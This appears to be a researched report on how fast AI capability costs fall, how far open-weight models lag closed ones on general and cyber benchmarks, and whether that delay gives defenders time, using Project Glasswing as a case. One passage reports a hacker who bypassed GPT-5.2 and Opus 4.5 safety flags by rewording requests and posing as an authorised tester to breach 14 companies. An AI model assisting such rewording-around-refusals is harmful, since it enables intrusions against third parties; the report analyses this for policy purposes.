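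The researchers then extrapolated to the scale of large models in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. The largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the measured trend would change the total considerably.

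Sanderson and colleagues found a similar divide. On a small language model, three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined saving of about 3.5-fold. Other techniques made small models worse. Mixture-of-experts, for example, adds the work of choosing between experts, and an expert in a small model may be too small to learn much. In a large model, Sanderson and colleagues estimated the saving in training at about sevenfold.

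*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) uses multi-query attention to show how easily researchers can overlook a technique that mainly helps large models. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and mostly tested it on small models that had plenty of memory, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were much larger.

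If the biggest gains appear only at large scale, companies with the most computing power will find them first and benefit most. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations now train models at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

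### How long the expensive period lasts

A starting price P that falls by an annual factor f reaches a threshold K when P / f^t = K, so the length of the expensive period in years is

T = ln(P / K) / ln(f)

The table shows how long a thousandfold fall takes, for example from $50,000 to $50.

| Annual factor | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 1.9 |

The annual factor is the product of the factors for algorithms, hardware and competition. We can use Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how the expensive period would change if algorithms stopped improving, or if the algorithmic factor doubled from about 3 to about 6 a year.

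| Case | Annual factor | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, as measured | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, no algorithmic gains | 1.7 | 13.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, algorithmic factor doubled | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Mock AIME, as measured | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Mock AIME, no algorithmic gains | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Mock AIME, algorithmic factor doubled | 23.3 | 2.2 |

Without algorithmic gains, the expensive period for GPQA Diamond would be more than three times as long. Doubling the algorithmic factor would shorten the period by only about 14 months, because the formula uses the logarithm of the annual factor.

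The two cases without algorithmic gains probably overstate how quickly prices would fall. They assume that competition could keep cutting the markup for years, but a seller can't charge far below cost for long. In the AIME case, the markup would have to shrink more than 100-fold. At Anthropic's ratio of $1.82 in revenue to each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure, selling at cost would cut its prices by only about 45%. If competition could cut prices by a factor of 1.82 in total and the rest had to come from hardware improvements, a thousandfold fall would take almost 18 years.

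By the same formula, a single new technique that cuts the price by a factor of k on top of the usual trend shortens the expensive period by ln(k) / ln(f) years. If prices are already falling 5.3-fold a year, a one-off tenfold saving brings the threshold forward by about 17 months.

### What could slow the fall

The price of computation doesn't always fall. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* reports that contract prices for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. It forecasts little new factory capacity before 2027 or 2028. A memory shortage particularly affects mixture-of-experts models, which reduce the arithmetic needed but still have to store all their parameters.

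Rental prices also rose. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius had announced increases of 17% to 21% for four types of Nvidia chip from 1 October 2026. By late November, the market looked less tight. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose over the week to $9.52 an hour, while the more expensive B300's fell.

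At that price, 16-bit computing power costs more to rent on the newer B200 than on an H100 from one of the specialist companies in *AquiLLM*. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different months and sources, but it suggests that people who rent chips may not always get the steady 30% yearly improvement seen in purchase prices.

A chip shortage would have to last for years to lengthen the expensive period much. If chip prices rose by 20% in one year and then went back to falling by 30% a year, the GPQA Diamond threshold would be reached about four months later. If they rose by 20% every year, a thousandfold fall in cost would take 6.1 years, compared with 4.1 years if they fell by 30% every year.

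Greater efficiency may keep chips expensive. Epoch AI argues that when AI becomes more efficient, developers have more reason to train larger models and customers use AI for more work, so total spending on computation rises. Spending on AI chips grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This could change if people come to have as much AI as they want, as happened with ordinary computers after 2000.

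Another limit is how small a useful model can be. The price of reaching the lowest GPQA Diamond scores fell by only 1.7-fold a year, not much faster than the price of hardware. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take 13 years. The models that reach those scores are already small, so developers may have little room to shrink them further. If harder capabilities follow the same path, their prices will fall quickly while only large models have them, then more slowly as the models approach their minimum size.

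### What could speed it up

AI systems already help with AI research, and they could find new ways to save computation faster than people do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether these savings could make progress keep accelerating. In its model, AI researchers run on a fixed number of chips, so reducing the computation each one needs lets more of them work at once. Each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas, so the next one takes more effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling total research effort makes AI more than twice as efficient.

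The paper estimates that each doubling has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough, with a wide 95% interval of about 1.4 to 5.7 times. The share of research tasks that AI can do also has to grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The paper warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the data are poor and come from past AI development.

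The expensive period could shorten considerably even without a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI researchers helped produce two years of algorithmic gains in one, the yearly algorithmic factor for GPQA Diamond would rise from 3.2 to 10.4, and a thousandfold fall in price would take about 2.4 years.

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could seriously limit progress. If the largest savings appear only in large models, AI researchers will need a lot of computing power to find and test them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might quickly find many small savings but miss the largest ones. Josephson therefore expects the speed of any takeoff to depend on how easily AI can find techniques that work only at large scale.

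## How soon anyone can download and run the same capability

A capability can become cheap while its developer still controls access to it, because the developer of a closed model can block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone who wants to use a new capability without supervision therefore faces both the price and the developer's control. The price falls gradually, but the control ends as soon as any developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

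OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answers a GPQA Diamond question for 0.04 cents, but every request goes through OpenAI, which supervises its use. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page and run it without supervision, but hosting it is expensive. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Specialist cloud companies rent out these chips for $2 to $3.50 an hour each, so all 35 would cost $70 to $123 an hour, or more than $600,000 for a full year.

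Most users avoid that expense by paying Moonshot to run the model for them. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the average cost at $2.11 per task on its general index. Someone renting the chips at $70 an hour would have to complete 33 tasks an hour to match that price, so complete privacy is expensive for anyone with few tasks.

A model's price does not show who controls it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices OpenAI charges for its closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

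### The lag on general ability

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 index points behind the best closed one.

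The lag on any given day, measured in months, is the time since the closed frontier was last no better than the best open-weight model available that day. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had reached the frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, five months earlier. The lag then grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

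The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably being worse. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

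Dividing the gap in points by the speed of the frontier gives another estimate:

lag in years = gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months. The same index can give a lag of four, six or seven months, and four months is best read as the earliest that an open-weight model might have caught up.

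The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking on this index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months and about 7 points for 2023 to October 2025. But the lag varies widely between models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' index, shows a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include most of the recent open-weight leaders, have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

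### Running a model at home

Few people own the hardware to run the largest models they can download. CodeSOTA (2026) lists 32 GB of memory for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. A model with 32 billion parameters fits on it at 4 or 8 bits per parameter, but DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs 336 GB even at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 1,400 GB, as much as 44 of these cards have.

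Home users therefore have to wait for a much smaller model with the same ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

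Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Its estimate is also more than a year old, and the largest open-weight models have grown much larger since. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. That would be about two years after closed models reached roughly that level, a lag at least twice as long as Epoch AI's estimate. This is one speaker's forecast, but Osman is enthusiastic about running AI at home and has no obvious reason to be pessimistic.

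### The lag on cyber capability

Researchers have measured the lag between frontier and open-weight models most thoroughly for cyberattacks, because governments test new models for this ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

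AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has 96 tasks but used only these 70 so that it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

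The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours to complete. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Result on short tasks | Result on the 32-step range | Cost of a full-length run |
|---|---|---|---|
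| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

A run of the same length cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. V4-Pro was therefore about 70 times cheaper per run than Opus 4.5, but it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models of its time. Because an attack that stalls halfway has failed, the price per success (the cost-of-pass) matters more than the price per run.

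The price comparison is fairer for short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The second pair shows a 45-fold saving within five months, but only on tasks that were easy for both models. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

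Later estimates fall in or near the same range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of cyber benchmarks and tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A study described in the newsletter Import AI, reposted by 4o4-ai, rated tasks by how long they take human professionals and estimated that the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3 brought strong autonomous hacking ability to open-weight models about five months after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and they describe similar kinds of ability, which doesn't mean the two models score the same.

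### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3, the next candidate, did not repeat it when AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step range on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten runs, and the two best models completed it six and seven times. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models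 averaged 76.2%.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later, and this time an open-weight model reached the higher level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June 2026 on three new ranges with stronger security. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives AISI's detailed results.

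| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, starting inside it | Completed 3 of 10 | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, starting outside it | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If the failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success, including failures, was about $140 on the first range and $420 on the second.

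These numbers can't show which model is better, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time and one that succeeds 65% of the time could both plausibly complete three runs out of ten. The ranges were also easier than many real targets, since nobody was defending them and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". Moonshot first offered the model only through its own service and published the weights in November, so the wait for a downloadable copy was closer to five months. AISI expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 during 2027.

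AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive cyber ability before publishing the weights. AISI nevertheless found that the model refused none of AISI's tasks. The reduction may have affected skills that AISI did not test this time, such as turning software flaws into working attacks.

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and evaluators have since estimated that it trails the leading models by 3.4 to almost 7 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for general and cyber ability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses four tests of AI agent tasks, such as programming and online research.

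| Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues' agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The length of the task probably explains part of the spread. A range requires a model to plan and keep going for dozens of steps, so a model can fail even if it has each skill it needs. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because a step was too hard or because it lost track of the task. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

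Researchers also measure the lag from different starting points. Epoch AI averages it over every day, including the weeks when no new open-weight model appears. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match the model that began each new phase of progress. They found 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 months for agents, and conclude that the time halves with each phase. But that drop is 29% to 44%, which is less than half, and there have been only three phases so far.

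All these studies measure the lag from the day a closed model came out, although its developer may have had it for months by then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the public could use the related model Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a lag of four and a half months brings the total to more than eight months.

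The date to count from depends on who is studying the capability. A company's own safety staff can start the day training ends. Outside evaluators and the public usually have to wait for the release, so they have less time before anyone can download and run the same capability.

### Whether open models are further behind than their scores suggest

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test can matter. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

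| Test | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Every model scores close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so GLM-5.2's similar scores to closed models released a few weeks or months earlier are little evidence of how large the gap is. The two software tests leave more room for scores to differ. GPT-5.5's odds of passing were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the published test and about 5 times on the unpublished one.

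Cloutier and colleagues consider it easy to train a model for the published tests, and such training could explain this difference. But rewriting a whole program may be harder than fixing a single bug, so two tests aren't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from such training.

Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on its own test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

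Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the sharpest contrast between general performance and hacking ability. It had no lag behind GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index, where it scored 55 to Astra's 53, but it failed all 12 of its runs on AISI's well-secured network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded there in every run they completed. When Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters might be the cause, because they block advanced hacking requests and a developer who distils a Claude model would therefore get few examples of that skill.

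The comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof.

Open-weight models may also be better than some of these tests suggest. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them in July because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can train it further or build better tools around it, so its score may rise after the first weeks.

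For anyone deciding when to be ready, overestimating the lag before open-weight models catch up is more dangerous than underestimating it. Four months is a sensible assumption for short, well-defined tasks. The evidence supports a longer lag for long attacks on well-defended targets, but its length is unknown because nobody has yet seen an open-weight model catch up on AISI's hardest range.

### Which barrier ends first

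If the price of a capability falls by a factor of f each year, it falls by a factor of f^(m/12) during a lag of m months. The table uses three values of f, which are the 5.3 that Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, Roodman's average of 13, and the 75 that Roodman and Bye found for capabilities that have just appeared.

| Annual factor | Price fall in 4 months | Price fall in 7 months |
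|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 13 | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 75 | 4.2-fold | 12-fold |

A capability that starts out very expensive will therefore usually still be expensive when an open-weight model catches up. At the two lower rates, work as difficult as Claude Mythos Preview's $100,000 attack on HAWK would cost between $22,000 and $57,000 after four to seven months. A government or a wealthy criminal group could then pay for it without any developer monitoring its use, but most individuals would have to wait years longer before they could afford it.

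When a capability is cheap from the start, its price causes no such delay. The attacks in AISI's December test cost $140 to $420 per success, which almost anyone could have afforded. For about five months, closed developers' control over their models was the main thing that kept that ability from the public.

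## The argument that the delay gives society time to prepare

If a dangerous capability will be widely available in a few months or years, people could use the delay to protect themselves. For example, a software company could fix the flaws that a new model can find before criminals get an equally good model. Several researchers have built policy proposals on this idea. Anthropic tried it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the weakness in HAWK.

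### Wider access and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of falling costs. Their model covers the cost of training. If a developer spends i dollars, then

performance = f(g(i))

where g(i) is the amount of computation the money buys and f turns that computation into performance. Better chips improve g, and better algorithms improve f. As both improve, a given level of performance takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum of money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

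Suppose training a model with a certain capability costs $50 million when the capability first appears, and that cost falls tenfold a year. A laboratory with $100 million can train one immediately. A company with $1 million can train an equally capable model in less than two years, and an enthusiast with $10,000 can in less than four. But after four years, the laboratory's $100 million buys as much training as $1 trillion would have bought at the start. The laboratory will probably discover each new danger first, and it will have a stronger model to defend against that danger when it spreads.

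Leading developers have increased their spending much faster than everyone else, which widens that lead. A ceiling on performance narrows it, because a leader whose model already does a task almost perfectly can't improve much while others catch up. If a developer publishes a model's weights, which Pilz and colleagues call irreversible, anyone can also skip the cost of training.

### Adaptation buffers

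Most efforts to make AI safer change the model or limit who can use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that these approaches become less practical as more people can build a given model. They want society to adapt as well, which means reducing the harm a capability does without changing the capability or how far it spreads.

One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, gets into its systems and sells its secrets to a foreign state. The company could hide its staff's contact details, which would make the attack harder to attempt. It could train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files, so that an attempt is more likely to fail. It could also keep false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft does less damage.

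In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the best models gain a capability and when widely available models do. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner proposes using the buffer as an alternative to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI away from bad actors indefinitely.

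Toner thinks nonproliferation would fail because the equipment needed for a given capability keeps getting cheaper. If a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Toner does support short delays, such as waiting before releasing an open-weight model. Better forecasts would also give people more time to prepare, because they could start earlier.

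### The argument in five premises

For the delay to protect people, five things have to be true:

1. The capability appears first where few people can run it.
2. While it is costly, harmful use is rare.
3. Someone notices the capability at the start.
4. Protective work takes less time than the delay.
5. The protection still holds once the capability is cheap.

If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. Partial protection is still worth having. Toner accepts that very fast progress could make the buffers too short, and argues only that using them well is a better plan than trying to restrict access permanently.

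### Where a capability first appears

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive general-purpose models, but note an exception in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and many organisations could afford to train one from the beginning.

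A capability could also appear in models that people have already downloaded, which would leave society no time to prepare. Toner worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

The record so far mostly supports the premise for general-purpose models. Mythos Preview came from one of the largest AI companies, and nobody could use it without Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic's decision to restrict access limited the number of users more than the price did. When AISI tested a comparable open-weight model later in the year, a successful attack cost a few hundred dollars. Another developer might have sold the same capability to anyone from the first day.

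### Harm from many uses and harm from one success

A high price prevents some kinds of harm much better than others. For example, two capabilities might each cost $10,000 per attempt when they first appear and become ten times cheaper every year. One is fraud, in which an AI system persuades strangers to send money and collects an average of $20 per attempt, including failures. The other is sabotage, in which each attempt has a 10% chance of shutting down a city's water supply. A criminal group has $100,000 to spend.

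| Time since first appearance | Price per attempt | Attempts for $100,000 | Money collected by fraud | Chance of at least one successful sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 10 | $200 | 65% |
| 1 year | $1,000 | 100 | $2,000 | over 99.9% |
| 2 years | $100 | 1,000 | $20,000 | over 99.9% |
| 3 years | $10 | 10,000 | $200,000 | over 99.9% |

The last column is 1 − 0.9^n, where n is the number of attempts. Fraud loses money until the price drops below $20, after about two years and eight months. Until then, price alone gives good protection against anyone who wants a profit. Saboteurs have a 65% chance of success on the first day, so the falling price makes little difference for them.

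Price does limit how many groups can try sabotage. A group with $1,000 can't afford a single attempt at first, but two years later it can afford ten and has the same 65% chance of success. If small groups greatly outnumber large ones, most of the danger may still come after the price falls. But relying on the price for protection requires confidence that nobody with $100,000 wants to attack the water supply.

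The table assumes that attempts are independent. A real model might fail for the same reason every time, and the water company might notice the first few attempts. Either would make extra attempts less useful, so being able to afford more of them would matter even less.

Hacking can combine both kinds of harm. A search for an unknown flaw might cost as much as the $100,000 attack on HAWK, but the finder could then use the flaw against thousands of victims. A high price per search would not protect them once one search had succeeded.

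Harmful use can also start while developers still control access. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker got what they wanted by rewording the request. The case shows that keeping a model closed gives weak protection once an ordinary criminal can afford to use it, but it is little evidence about expensive capabilities, because both models were on general sale.

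### Noticing the danger early

Developers who don't test thoroughly may miss a dangerous capability until the public has it, as Pilz and colleagues warn. Testing with too little computation has the same effect, as AISI's results with different token limits show.

With Mythos Preview, the warning came early. Anthropic and some of its partners had already used the model for several weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. A warning can even come before the capability. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research, its online research tool, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner argues that the buffer for that capability had therefore already begun.

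The warning also has to reach people who can act on it. Hospitals may not know that a model can break into their systems, even if its developer does. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to set up formal arrangements for leading developers to share what they learn.

### Time to act

If it takes n months to notice a capability and w months to protect against it, society is ready in time only if

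n + w < d

where d is the delay before the capability becomes widely available. Bernardi and colleagues give reasons to expect w to be large. People first have to identify the risk, then choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works. With smoking, this took decades after the dangers were common knowledge. The public and the authorities had to agree on what to do, and Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to demand more of institutions because it changes so quickly. Some responses also need several countries to cooperate.

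A five-month delay is far too short for a change like that, but many protective measures are much quicker. A programmer can often fix a software flaw in days or weeks. Other work can begin before anyone knows exactly which threat is coming. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many diseases. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of backup power for hospitals, which helps however an attacker shuts down the electricity grid. Such preparation also reduces w for later threats.

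### Whether the protection lasts

Attackers benefit from the performance effect too, so a defence that works against this year's cheap models may fail against next year's. The usual reply is that leading developers will have better models by then and can find new weaknesses first. That is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it, but less so in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

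Partial protection can also be less effective than it sounds. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker's search has a 20% chance of finding each one. If defenders fix 90 of them, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten (1 − 0.8^10). Defenders would have to fix 99 to reduce that chance to 20%.

This example makes attacks look easier than they often are, because an attacker may need several flaws at once. Mythos Preview had to combine several flaws in Linux, the software that runs most servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a machine. Fixing any one of them could have stopped that attack. Measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login also help against flaws nobody has found yet.

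### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* on 7 April 2026 to give defenders first access to Mythos Preview, a model it had concluded could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The 11 launch partners were mostly large technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, but also included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, enough for a thousand searches as expensive as the one on HAWK, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

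Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, and that defending the world's digital infrastructure "might take years". It didn't say how many months it expected its lead to last, but by its own account the work would probably take longer than the delay.

The delay was about five months if it ended with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, or seven if it ended in November, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

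Anthropic widened access during those months. In June, it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it began using Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan business customers' code. These customers received the model's findings but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions after verifying their identities.

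### What the defenders found

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A new release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

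Anthropic disclosed much larger numbers in October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had produced another 5,500 by October. So far, more than 33,000 of these have been of high or critical severity. Only some partners had answered Anthropic's survey, and the company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

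These disclosures suggest that important software contained far more serious flaws than anyone had realised, and that finding them is no longer the slowest step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people couldn't check the findings fast enough. Cheaper inference would produce more findings but wouldn't add people to check them.

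### What the maintainers fixed

The most detailed record of fixes covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. Those scans account for only about 4% of the verified flaws disclosed in October.

| Open-source findings | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
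| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If they did most of that work in the seven months after the launch, they patched about 90 a month. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take about four more years. Some of those may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check.

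Patching a single flaw and publishing its details could take about two months, well within the delay. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By convention, researchers publish the details 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But the two-week average probably reflects the easier cases, since maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

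A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many do. The unpatched flaws become more dangerous as capable models spread. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, warned in June that attackers might find some of them before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic keeps the details secret, but an attacker with a similar model can search the same public code.

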